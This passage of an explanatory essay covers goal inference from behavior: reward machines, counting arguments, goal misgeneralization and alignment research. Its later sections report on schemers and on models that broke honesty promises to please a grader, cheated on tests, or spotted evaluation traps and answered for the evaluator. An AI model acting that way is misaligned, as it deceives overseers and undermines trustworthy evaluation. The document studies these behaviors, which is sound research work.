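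Some of this extra probability is meaningful. A goal that requires the same five conditions in a set sequence has only one valid order, and specifying that order takes about 7 bits that the unordered goal doesn't need. Adding the probabilities of the unordered goal's 120 orders accounts for this difference. But the 14 ways to place the brackets come only from the notation, and they would disappear if `and` took a list of conditions, with no change to the agent.

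Keeping the shortest program doesn't avoid such accidents. The grammar with `and` and the grammar with `or` can express the same 16 functions, but swapping one for the other reverses the odds between "both" and "either", whichever method is used.

Equal weights are unaffected by that swap, but the probabilities they produce depend on which predicates the grammar includes. Adding "the light is on" gives 256 functions, of which only 16 ignore the light, so an observer who weighted them equally would be 94% sure that the agent's goal involves the light. Equal weighting is also impossible if there are infinitely many classes, unless the observer limits the size of the programs.

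Equivalent versions of a formula can also help a search find new formulas, which is a practical reason not to merge them too early. For this reason, HierBOSSS, a symbolic regression method in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025), keeps them as separate models during the search and identifies the equivalent ones afterwards. A search for goals could do the same, then add up the probabilities within each class.

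### When the planner is also unknown

All of this assumes the observer knows the planner. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer who prefers simpler explanations could identify both the planner and the reward. They suppose the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so no further observation can help.

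Any reward fits any behavior if the planner is strange enough. For an agent that always goes right, three *degenerate* pairs fit as well as an exact optimizer pursuing Coin:

- a planner that goes right whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for going right and 0 for going left

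These pairs are always close to the simplest possible. The shortest program that produces a pair fitting the behavior needs only a few more instructions to apply the pair's planner to its reward, which gives the agent's policy, and then turn that policy into one of the three pairs. The number of extra instructions doesn't grow with the complexity of the behavior. Similarly, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back gives a pair of about the same length with the opposite goal. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, since a planner that ignores the reward can run as fast as the policy itself.

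Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but this part is a conjecture. Their main reason is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine.

Critics reply that a complicated pair can still be the shortest one that produces complicated behavior. If the reasonable pair is what generates the behavior, the degenerate pairs have to contain it and add something. Even a small addition matters, because ten extra bits make a pair about 1,000 times less probable. This argument answers the conjecture well but is weaker against the reversed goal. Reversing the signs twice returns the original pair, so there is no general reason for the reasonable one to be shorter. The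 result also depends on the language. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol 0.

Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Empty initial conditions plus a law that lists everything that happens would be a degenerate explanation of the universe, yet physicists don't worry about it. One answer is that physicists can set up new starting conditions and test whether a law still holds. The agent's observer can't run a similar test to separate the pairs, because the observer is assumed to have already seen what the agent does in every situation, and the pairs still agree.

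What people say about their goals is also behavior, so using it as evidence requires an assumption about when people are honest and know what they want. Given such an assumption, someone who says they should be exercising instead of watching television seems to rule out a reward of 0 for everything. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative* and think that people share many of them.

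Program text can help distinguish goals that produce the same behavior. In one example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob to win it. Her move is the same, but one algorithm judges from the cards that she will win, while the other judges from Bob's confidence that he will. An observer who merged the two algorithms because they led to the same move would lose this evidence about her goal. To use the evidence, the observer would still need to know what the variables inside Alice's head refer to.

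### Counting the goals of trained systems

A dispute about the goals of trained AI systems depends on the same choice of what to count. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce a *schemer*, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal could motivate one, while a model that values good performance for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, so more of the models that perform well are schemers. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of this counting argument, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer only justify taking the possibility seriously.

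Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Nearly all of these functions are wrong on almost every other problem, yet real networks learn to add.

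Defenders of counting reply that we should count programs instead of functions. Suppose programs are 20 bits long. A general rule for addition takes 8 bits, and the computer ignores the other 12. A lookup table needs 16 bits to store the training answers, and the last 4 bits determine its answers to everything else.

| What the observer counts | General rule | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 4,096 | 16 |
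| Functions | 1 | 16 |
| Behaviors on the training problems | 1 | the same 1 |

Counting programs favors the general rule by 256 to 1, while counting functions favors the lookup tables by 16 to 1. Counting behaviors in training doesn't distinguish between them. Counting programs is the same as the adding method, with unused bits in place of redundant clauses, and it correctly predicts that the network generalizes.

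Counting programs doesn't settle whether schemers outnumber models with the intended goal. Suppose that programs are 20 bits long and a model with the intended goal takes 12 bits, which leaves 8 bits free and gives 256 versions. If the planning and pretense that a schemer needs take 10 bits, the other 10 can specify any goal, and there are 1,024 schemers. If they take 14 bits, there are only 64. Counting functions favors schemers in both cases, but the count of programs depends on how many bits the machinery for scheming takes compared with the intended goal. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real network.

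Belrose and Pope also reject the count of goals for another reason. They think a goal is only a way of summarizing behavior, and that a network has no separate slot where training could put one goal or another. To the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, they answer that nothing in the frog determines which. In their view, if the frog behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet, it is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters. This answer works for a frog whose pond stays the same. Coin and Right end also summarize the same walk down the corridor, but they lead to opposite predictions once someone moves the coin.

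Programs are only a stand-in for the numerical weights of a fixed-size network, which are what training searches. A goal's relevant probability is the chance that training arrives at weights that produce it, and many different weights can produce the same function. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. These bad networks often lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so training evidently doesn't pick at random among the weights that fit.

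*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from 2026, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

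In the comments on the essay, one reader replies that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space of goals unless someone built in a preference for them. The essay's author responds by analogy that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily because it selects for them. The author still accepts a counting argument as some evidence, but gives it less weight the further its space of possibilities is from how the systems are actually trained.

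## Experiments that enumerate goal machines from behavior and choose tests between them

The relative odds of two goals depend on the observer's prior. An observer can postpone choosing a prior by listing every goal that fits the agent's behavior and comparing them. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) does this for goals expressed as reward machines. The observer sees only how the agent acts, not the rewards or the machine.

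### Different behavior means different nodes

The agent moves through an environment with finitely many states, each of which has one label, such as "room A". The reward machine reads the label of every state the agent enters. Shehab and colleagues call the machine's states *nodes*, to avoid confusion with the states of the environment. The agent chooses each action using only the current node and the environment's state. The planner is the one with a bonus for keeping choices random.

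The observer knows the environment and the labels. For each state, and each sequence of labels that can lead there, the observer also knows the probability of each action.

In the patrol task, a robot moves around a grid of 16 cells divided into rooms A, B, C and D. It has to visit the rooms in that order, and it sometimes slips into a neighboring cell. After its first visit to A, the robot heads for B. If it slips back into A after visiting B, it heads for C. The robot may be in the same cell both times but acts differently, so the machine must be in different nodes after the histories "A" and "A, B, A".

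By the same reasoning, any two histories after which the agent behaves differently in the same state must end in different nodes. Identical behavior doesn't prove that two histories end in the same node, because an agent may behave identically in two different nodes.

### Listing every machine that fits

Shehab and colleagues turn the search into a problem for a *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a set of constraints. They use one variable for each combination of a node, a label and a next node. For example, one variable is true if label B takes the machine from node 2 to node 3. A machine with four nodes and four labels needs 64 variables. Each of the 16 pairs of a node and a label must lead to exactly one of the four nodes, which leaves 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible machines.

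When behavior distinguishes two histories, the method adds a constraint that they must end in different nodes. It starts with a single node and adds nodes until the solver finds a machine. To list all machines of a given size, it excludes each solution it finds and runs the solver again until no solutions remain.

An optional rule makes the search much faster. If a label leads into a node, reading that label again must keep the machine there. With four nodes, this rule leaves 41 possible arrangements for each label, or about 2.8 million machines. The method can then treat "A, A, A, B" as the same history as "A, B". In the patrol task, this cut the number of separated pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 6.97 seconds to 0.81.

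The rule assumes that the agent's goal doesn't depend on how long a condition lasts. It therefore excludes every goal that does, such as keeping a ball in a bin for two consecutive states, even if that goal is not a duplicate of another. Shehab and colleagues recommend the rule only if the observer already knows that durations don't matter.

Histories can be arbitrarily long, so the observer also needs a limit on the length to consider. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² are enough, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is the largest number of nodes the machine could have.

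To see why, suppose a candidate machine is wrong, but only two very long histories reveal the mistake. The candidate sends both to the same node, although the agent behaves differently after them in the same state. If we run the true machine and the candidate side by side on one of these histories, the situation at each step consists of the environment's state, the true machine's node and the candidate's node, so there are at most |S| × u × u situations. A history with more steps than that must visit some situation twice. We can cut out everything between the two visits, and the shortened history is still possible and ends in the same state and the same two nodes.

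Repeating this for both histories gives a pair no longer than |S| × u². The true machine ends in the same nodes as before, so the agent still behaves differently after the two histories, but the candidate still sends both to one node. The short pair is therefore enough to rule out the candidate.

### Four tasks

For the patrol task, the theorem guarantees that histories of up to 16 × 4² = 256 labels are enough, but in practice histories of up to 6 were enough. The other tasks also needed histories far shorter than the guaranteed length.

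| Task | States | Longest history used | Length the theorem guarantees | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 6 | 256 | 6, all renamings of one |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 144 | Renamings of one |
| Stack blocks as a, then b, then c | 60 | 9 | 540 | 2, both renamings of one |
| Stack blocks as a, then b, avoiding d | 60 | 8 | 960 with four nodes, 540 with three | More than 1,000 with four nodes, renamings of one with three |

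The six patrol machines differ only in how the solver numbers the nodes. The starting node is always number 1, so the solver can number the other three in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. A fixed numbering order, like the one used after automaton minimization, would leave only one machine.

The hallway environment has fewer cells than the first grid, but an observer needs longer histories in it. The shortest history that visits A, B and C in order is "A, hallway, B, hallway, C", compared with "A, B, C" in the first grid. The history length an observer needs therefore depends on the environment as well as the goal.

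In the last two tasks, a robot arm moves three colored blocks between three piles. The blocks have 60 possible configurations. A few configurations have labels such as a and b, and the rest share the label I, for intermediate.

These counts cover only the machine's nodes and the transitions between them. A separate step uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on pairs of states and nodes to find rewards that explain the agent's policy. The familiar ambiguity about rewards remains in that step. Suppose the patrol machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching D at the end of each round, and γ is 0.9. Shaping it with a Φ of 1 in the node after C, and 0 in the others, produces a machine that gives 0.9 for reaching C, −0.1 for every step spent looking for D, and 0 for reaching D. The transitions and the agent's behavior are the same, but a reader would describe the two goals differently.

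Shehab and colleagues call two machines *policy-equivalent* in an environment if they lead to the same action probabilities in every state after every possible history. Machines that always give the same rewards for the same labels are policy-equivalent, and so are the two patrol machines above. For a machine with only one node, the definition reduces to the usual one for reward functions. The theorem guarantees that the method finds a machine in the right class, but the class may contain machines that look very different.

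### What the smallest machine leaves out

The last block-stacking task shows how different they can be. The robot should stack the blocks in configuration a and then b, without passing through configuration d. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing, whatever it does. The true machine has four nodes, which represent the start, having reached a, success and failure.

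After success or failure, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward. Because the planner includes a bonus for randomness, the robot chooses uniformly at random in both cases. The robot has succeeded after the history "a, I, b" and failed after "a, I, d, b", but its later actions don't reveal which happened.

More than 1,000 four-node machines fit because behavior never separates the two end nodes. For each label, the solver can loop each end node back to itself, send both to the first, or send both to the second. With the labels a, b, d and I, this gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements of the end nodes alone. The solver can also merge the end nodes and use the fourth node as a spare copy of another node.

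Only one three-node machine fits the behavior, apart from renaming. The behavior requires separate nodes for the start, for having reached a, and for the end, so success and failure must share the end node.

The smaller machine can still discourage the robot from passing through d. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A machine that gives a reward of 10 for finishing the stack, 0.2 for passing through d and nothing afterwards produces the same behavior as the true machine. But it no longer records whether the task succeeded. Someone checking whether the robot's goal distinguishes a finished stack from a ruined one would see a single end node and could conclude that it doesn't.

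The difference can also affect behavior if conditions change. Suppose someone adds a button that ends the episode. With the true machine, an exact optimizer that has finished the stack would never press the button, because doing so would give up a reward of 1 per step. With the smaller machine, it would have no more reward to lose, so it would be indifferent to pressing the button.

Changing the discount rate also separates the machines. Suppose the robot discounts at 0.5 and can either pass through d on its next move or finish the stack on its fifth. The true machine's stream of rewards is now worth only 2, so finishing is worth 0.5⁴ × 2 = 0.125, and the robot instead passes through d for the reward of 0.2. With the smaller machine, finishing is worth 0.5⁴ × 10 = 0.625, so an observer who kept that machine would wrongly predict that the robot avoids d.

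Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that small machines are useful because a learning agent converges faster with a minimal machine and people can interpret it more easily. But their learner sees the rewards. In the stacking task, it would see 1 per step after success and 0 after failure, so even the smallest machine that fit those rewards would need separate nodes for success and failure. An observer who sees only behavior can merge many more nodes, so choosing the smallest machine is riskier.

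Corazza and colleagues also deliberately merge machines that give the same reward on average after every sequence of labels. They prove that such machines have the same optimal policy. In their main example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum and takes it to a market where prices vary at random. A fixed price of 1 there, for instance, would be equivalent to a price that is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Merging the two works for an agent that maximizes its expected return, but an agent that dislikes risk might sell only at the fixed price.

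### Choosing which histories to check

In a follow-up study, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) also hide the labels. The observer sees only which cells the robot visits and has to work out both which cells share a label and how the machine's nodes connect. Histories of length |S| × u² are again enough, but checking them all soon becomes impractical. The patrol task has 382,000 paths of up to nine cells, and behavior separates about 414 million pairs of them.

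Most of these pairs add nothing. If a robot walks on without changing the machine's node, its longer history can't separate anything that its shorter one didn't. The new method therefore starts with all the short histories, lists the machines that fit and then looks for longer histories on which those machines disagree. It repeats the following steps, making the histories one cell longer each time:

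1. Draw a random sample of the candidate machines that still fit.
2. For each machine in the sample, search for pairs of paths that end in the same cell and that this machine sends to the same node.
3. Count how many machines in the sample send each pair to one node and how many to two. The pair's score is the smaller of these counts, so it is highest for an even split.
4. Check how the agent behaves after the 250 pairs with the highest scores. If it behaves differently after the two paths in a pair, add a constraint that they must end in different nodes.
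5. Run the solver again with the new constraints.

A test with an even split halves the list only if the agent behaves differently after the two paths. In that case, every machine that sends both paths to the same node is wrong. If the agent behaves the same, no machine is ruled out, because two different nodes can produce the same behavior.

An even split is still the best choice on average. Suppose a share p of the candidates sends both paths to one node, and every candidate is equally likely to be the true machine. The true machine then separates the paths with probability 1 − p. If its nodes all produce different behavior, the test removes a share p of the list whenever the paths are separated, so the expected share removed is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 25%. At p = 0.9 it falls to 9%, because the test has only a 10% chance of removing 90% of the list.

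In the patrol task, paths of up to six cells left 1,152 candidates. The correct answer is a set of 36, because there are 6 ways to name the nodes and 6 ways to name the labels once the first cell's label is fixed. Five perfect halvings would reduce the list from 1,152 to 36.

| Task and method | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol, sample of 200 candidates | 30 | 96.6% of trials reached the correct 36 by length 13 |
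| Patrol, sample of 100 candidates | 30 | 83.3% reached the correct 36 by length 13 |
| Patrol, random pairs | 30 | 378 candidates left on average at length 13 |
| Warehouse, sample of 100 candidates | 15 | All trials reached the correct set by length 12 |
| Warehouse, sample of 50 candidates | 15 | Settled on the correct set by length 18 |
| Warehouse, random pairs | 15 | No useful constraints even at length 20 |

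In the warehouse task, a robot carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The initial list of candidates was much longer for this task. Paths of up to three cells left more than 150,000, and Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 of them. Random pairs did badly here, probably because few of them separated any nodes that the earlier histories hadn't.

Choosing tests also saved computing resources. In the patrol task, checking everything up to length 9 took about 7,186 seconds and needed 24.76 GB for the separated pairs. The selective method reached length 13 in about 3,545 seconds and needed 0.147 GB for its pairs. Two thirds of that time was spent solving the initial problem with all paths of up to six cells, so a better choice of tests could not make the method much faster.

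The scoring rule would work poorly on the stacking task where the robot has to avoid d. With four nodes allowed, some candidates have separate nodes for success and failure and others don't. A pair with one successful history and one failed history could therefore split the candidates evenly and get a high score. But the robot acts at random after both histories, so the test would remove no candidates, however often the observer repeated it. Scoring pairs by the behavior each candidate predicts, instead of by its nodes, would avoid such wasted tests.

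The method also stops only when the remaining candidates are renamings of one machine, which would never happen in that task. Shehab and colleagues suggest that it could stop once all candidates are policy-equivalent, but leave such a check to future work. The check would save many tests for an observer who only wants to predict behavior in the same environment.

### From known policies to recorded behavior

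Both studies assume that the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities after any history it chooses to check. With a real agent, the observer would have to estimate them from recorded choices. Suppose a robot goes left 30% of the time after one history and 25% of the time after another. Even an observer who knew that the probability was one of these two figures would need about 470 recorded choices, on average, to favor the right one by 20 to 1. The patrol experiment checked up to 250 pairs at each of seven lengths, so repeating it with a physical robot could take a very long time.

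Estimation errors can make the solver discard the true machine. If chance makes two equal probabilities look different, the observer adds a constraint that the true machine violates, and the solver will probably add an extra node to fit the noise. An agent that is still learning would cause a similar problem. It acts differently after long histories because it has improved, but the solver can only represent the change as part of the goal.

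The published version of the first study, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to an observer who has only demonstrations rather than a known policy. It also goes beyond small grids with two more realistic examples, a robot arm that moves in continuous space and recordings from experiments with mice. Both tasks in the later study are still 16-cell grids.

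Other assumptions are harder to relax. The observer has to know the environment's dynamics and an upper limit on the number of nodes. If the limit is too low, the solver may find no machine, which at least reveals the error. If it is higher than necessary, the list may fill with machines that have spare nodes.

### Tests that separate programs

An observer who can change the environment has more powerful tests. The goals "coin", "end", "both" and "either" all fit the original corridor walk. In the test layout, with the coin in cell 0 and a final cell at each end, an exact optimizer with each goal would move as follows:

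| Goal | Starting in cell 1 | Starting in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | left | left |
| End | right | right |
| Either | left | right |
| Both | no preference | no preference |

Testing from both starting cells separates all four goals, provided that the observer repeats each test often enough to notice an agent with no preference. Testing from only one cell is not enough. The observer can identify the agent with the goal "either" because it goes to the nearer end each time.

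Jha and colleagues (2010) automated the search for tests of this kind in program synthesis. Their method finds a program that fits the examples, then uses a solver to find a second program that also fits and an input on which the two give different outputs. The user supplies the correct output for this *distinguishing input*, which rules out at least one of the programs. The process ends when the solver can't find such a program and input, which means that all the remaining programs compute the same function.

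When the candidates are goals, the search has to look for an environment in which the planner produces different policies for them. A distinguishing input is not enough, because the observer never sees the rewards. Finding such an environment takes much more computation, since the search has to solve a planning problem for each candidate in each environment it tries.

AlphaCode, a system DeepMind built for programming contests in 2022, generated a huge number of programs for each problem and kept those that passed the examples in the problem statement. It then ran the remaining programs on new inputs written by a second model and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, which didn't require the correct answers. It could submit only ten programs, so it took one from each of the largest groups.

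The same approach could shorten a list of goal programs. An observer could generate new layouts, run the planner with each goal in each layout, and group the goals that lead to the same moves. Goals in the same group could still lead to different moves in other layouts. Ranking the groups by size would favor goals that the generator can write in many ways.

In preference-based reward learning, a person compares pairs of trajectories, and the learner chooses which pairs to ask about. Methods that try to learn the exact reward may ask about differences that never affect behavior. For example, a person whose choices have a noise parameter of 1 prefers a path with the coin to an otherwise empty one about 73% of the time under Coin and 88% under Doubled coin. Repeating the question would separate the two rewards, but a robot that optimizes either one exactly would behave the same way. *A Generalized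 Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) proposes choosing questions that identify the reward only up to a chosen kind of behavioral equivalence.

Skipping questions is safe only with the right kind of equivalence. If the robot later has to weigh the coin against another reward, the difference between Coin and Doubled coin matters, and the learner won't have asked the questions that would have revealed it.

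### Reward code from demonstrations

Nobody can list every Python program the way a satisfiability solver can list every machine up to a fixed size. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write reward functions in Python after reading examples of expert behavior and of other behavior, such as random movement. A program's fitness is high if it gives large rewards in states from the expert runs and small rewards in states from the others. The language model revises programs after seeing states that they scored badly, and only the fittest are kept. After up to 100 rounds, GRACE returns the single fittest program.

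GRACE needs little data. It used 8 expert runs per task on tasks from BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions. The main comparison method, a neural network trained to tell expert behavior from other behavior, used 2,000. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards still matched or outperformed those trained with the network on nearly all the tasks.

GRACE does not check whether two programs in its population are equivalent. Equivalent programs have the same fitness, so they can fill the surviving places and leave less room for different goals. Checking for equivalence would also make the programs easier to understand. For example, the reward program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has two lines about the same measurement x. The code comments describe one as a bonus for negative x and the other as a penalty for positive x. The lines add 2 × min(0, x) and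 subtract 2 × max(0, x), which simplifies to −2|x|, so the program penalizes negative values of x as well as positive ones.

GRACE also doesn't look for rival programs that fit equally well but would lead to different behavior. Sapora and colleagues report two failures that such a search might have caught. In one task, the agent has to open two doors in a particular order, and GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. In the other, the agent has to move two balls to different rooms, and the reward sometimes counted picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. For the BabyAI tasks, GRACE treats only the last state of an expert run as a success. Both doors are open in that state whichever one the agent opened first, which is probably why the reward ignored the order.

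High accuracy on new examples did not rule out such problems. GRACE's rewards perfectly distinguished expert states from other states on all 20 BabyAI tasks. But in a task where the agent must open the door that matches a key's color, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. GRACE's reward could have expressed the wrong goal, or the right goal in a form that was hard to learn from.

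Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant counterexample easily fixes the errors with the doors and the balls. GRACE can generate counterexamples itself by training an agent on its current best reward and adding the agent's runs to the examples of nonexpert behavior. If the reward ignores the order of the doors, the agent will probably open them in the wrong order at some point, and the next version of the program can take this into account. Sapora and colleagues used this step in the robot simulations but not in BabyAI, where they judged it unnecessary.

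This kind of test works only if the wrong reward leads to different behavior in the training environment. In the original corridor, it would never cause GRACE to replace Right end with Coin. To expose the difference, GRACE would have to keep both programs and test them in a layout with the coin somewhere else.

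## Experiments with agents whose possible goals agree in training and part later

### CoinRun

Coin and Right end are simplified versions of two goals that researchers have separated in a trained agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

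An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

In the training levels, a program that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end of the level give the same score for every move the agent can make, so they lead to the same policy. They are different functions, though, and moving the coin gives them different policies.

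Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent's wrong goal was to move right or to reach the end wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Inferring the goal from these estimates would therefore lead to a different program than inferring it from the agent's moves.

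Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere, so the training levels didn't have to include every position in the test. The agent needed more variation in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in one corner. It kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

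### How many levels have to separate the goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if they have exactly the same optimal policies there, and proves that training in it can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every optimal policy for the wrong goal is also optimal for the intended one, even if the reverse is false. Training in such a level therefore can never penalize an agent for pursuing the wrong goal perfectly.

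Levels that distinguish the goals may be too rare to help. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave the wrong goal in place.

In three grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the percentage of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. In the first, a mouse has to reach cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, the mouse uses keys to open chests, and the wrong goal is to collect more keys than it needs. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in both until the percentage reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent the wrong goal.

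A second training method needed fewer of these levels. It favors levels where the agent's *regret* is high, meaning its return is far below the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so the method gives it more of those levels. In the corner task, it was enough for 1% of the original levels to be distinguishing. If none were, the method worked only when it could create distinguishing levels by editing existing ones.

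The method also needs a good estimate of the best possible return. In the key task, one version estimated it from the agent's own past results and did worse than ordinary training. High returns are hard to reach by chance in that task, so the agent's past results were a poor basis for the estimate.

### Identical training, different goals

Two agents can pursue different goals even if they train on the same task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that its goal depended more on color than on shape.

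In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified this maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

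Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this split to how computers store colors. A yellow pixel has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line from either channel. On a black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line predicted much of its preference between the gem and a red line (R² = 0.56).

If an agent looks for a signal in the green channel, neither "reach something yellow" nor "reach a line" describes its goal. A grammar with predicates for yellow things and lines but none for color channels can't express that goal. Several programs in the grammar may still fit the agent's behavior in training, and removing duplicates among them won't reveal that the right one is missing.

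In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Of these, 96 learned to reach one target and then a second. They kept some preference for features of the first target, even when the second didn't share them. Two agents can therefore behave alike on their latest task but choose differently in a new maze because of their earlier training. Shape influenced these agents more than color did, the reverse of the result with the gem and the red line.

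### Language models trained on two motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a similar ambiguity into the training of language models. The model chooses one of five ships for a trading run, and can do so by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. In a stage called midtraining, it first trains on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers with one of these motives. It then learns the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, and is tested on cases where they lead to different choices.

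| Motive in the documents | Choices that follow it after ambiguous examples | After 2% of the examples favor the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Both motives have the same outputs and the same policy on the ambiguous examples, and the documents largely determined which one the model followed in the test. But 164 conflicting examples were enough to override the documents. In ordinary chat, the two models that had read about the charter still knew its rules and endorsed it at about the same rates, so asking them about their goals would not have revealed the change.

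Two versions of the charter can also agree in training. Baines and colleagues ran another experiment in which the examples never depended on two of the charter's seven clauses, so a model could get every example right by following the other five. Reading about all seven beforehand raised the rate at which the largest model followed the remaining two from 19% to 53%. In a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

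The training method also mattered. In a third model, reading about the charter raised the rate of charter choices by 34% when the model learned by imitating the ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement without first reasoning in writing. A version that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit.

Adding new situations to training worked in CoinRun, but for some pairs of goals it never favors the intended one. A language model trained by reinforcement learning gets its reward from a *grader*, an automated process that scores its answers. The model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both goals lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. When the grader rewards something else, training favors the second goal.

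In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these goals by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task.

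They tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The goal of pleasing the grader therefore seems to have grown stronger during training.

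Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Opposite beliefs about the grader shifted the behavior of the open model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points, and the behavior of a version trained to cheat by 86 points.

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because stating the grader's preference in the prompt can reveal that the model is being tested. In some transcripts, a model identified the statement as a trap and chose the answer it expected an evaluator to prefer.

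### Lost competence, or no goal at all

An agent that misses the coin in a new level may be confused, or it may have no stable goal, only habits that happened to produce the right moves in training. In either case, replacing Coin with Right end on the observer's list would not help predict what the agent does in a third setting.

Several of the experiments measured competence separately from goals. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random agent took about 96. Most agents that preferred the gem were fast, so they could still navigate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in levels where the intended goal and the wrong goal called for different behavior. Agents with the wrong goal earned high returns when scored by that goal, whereas a confused agent would do badly by either goal.

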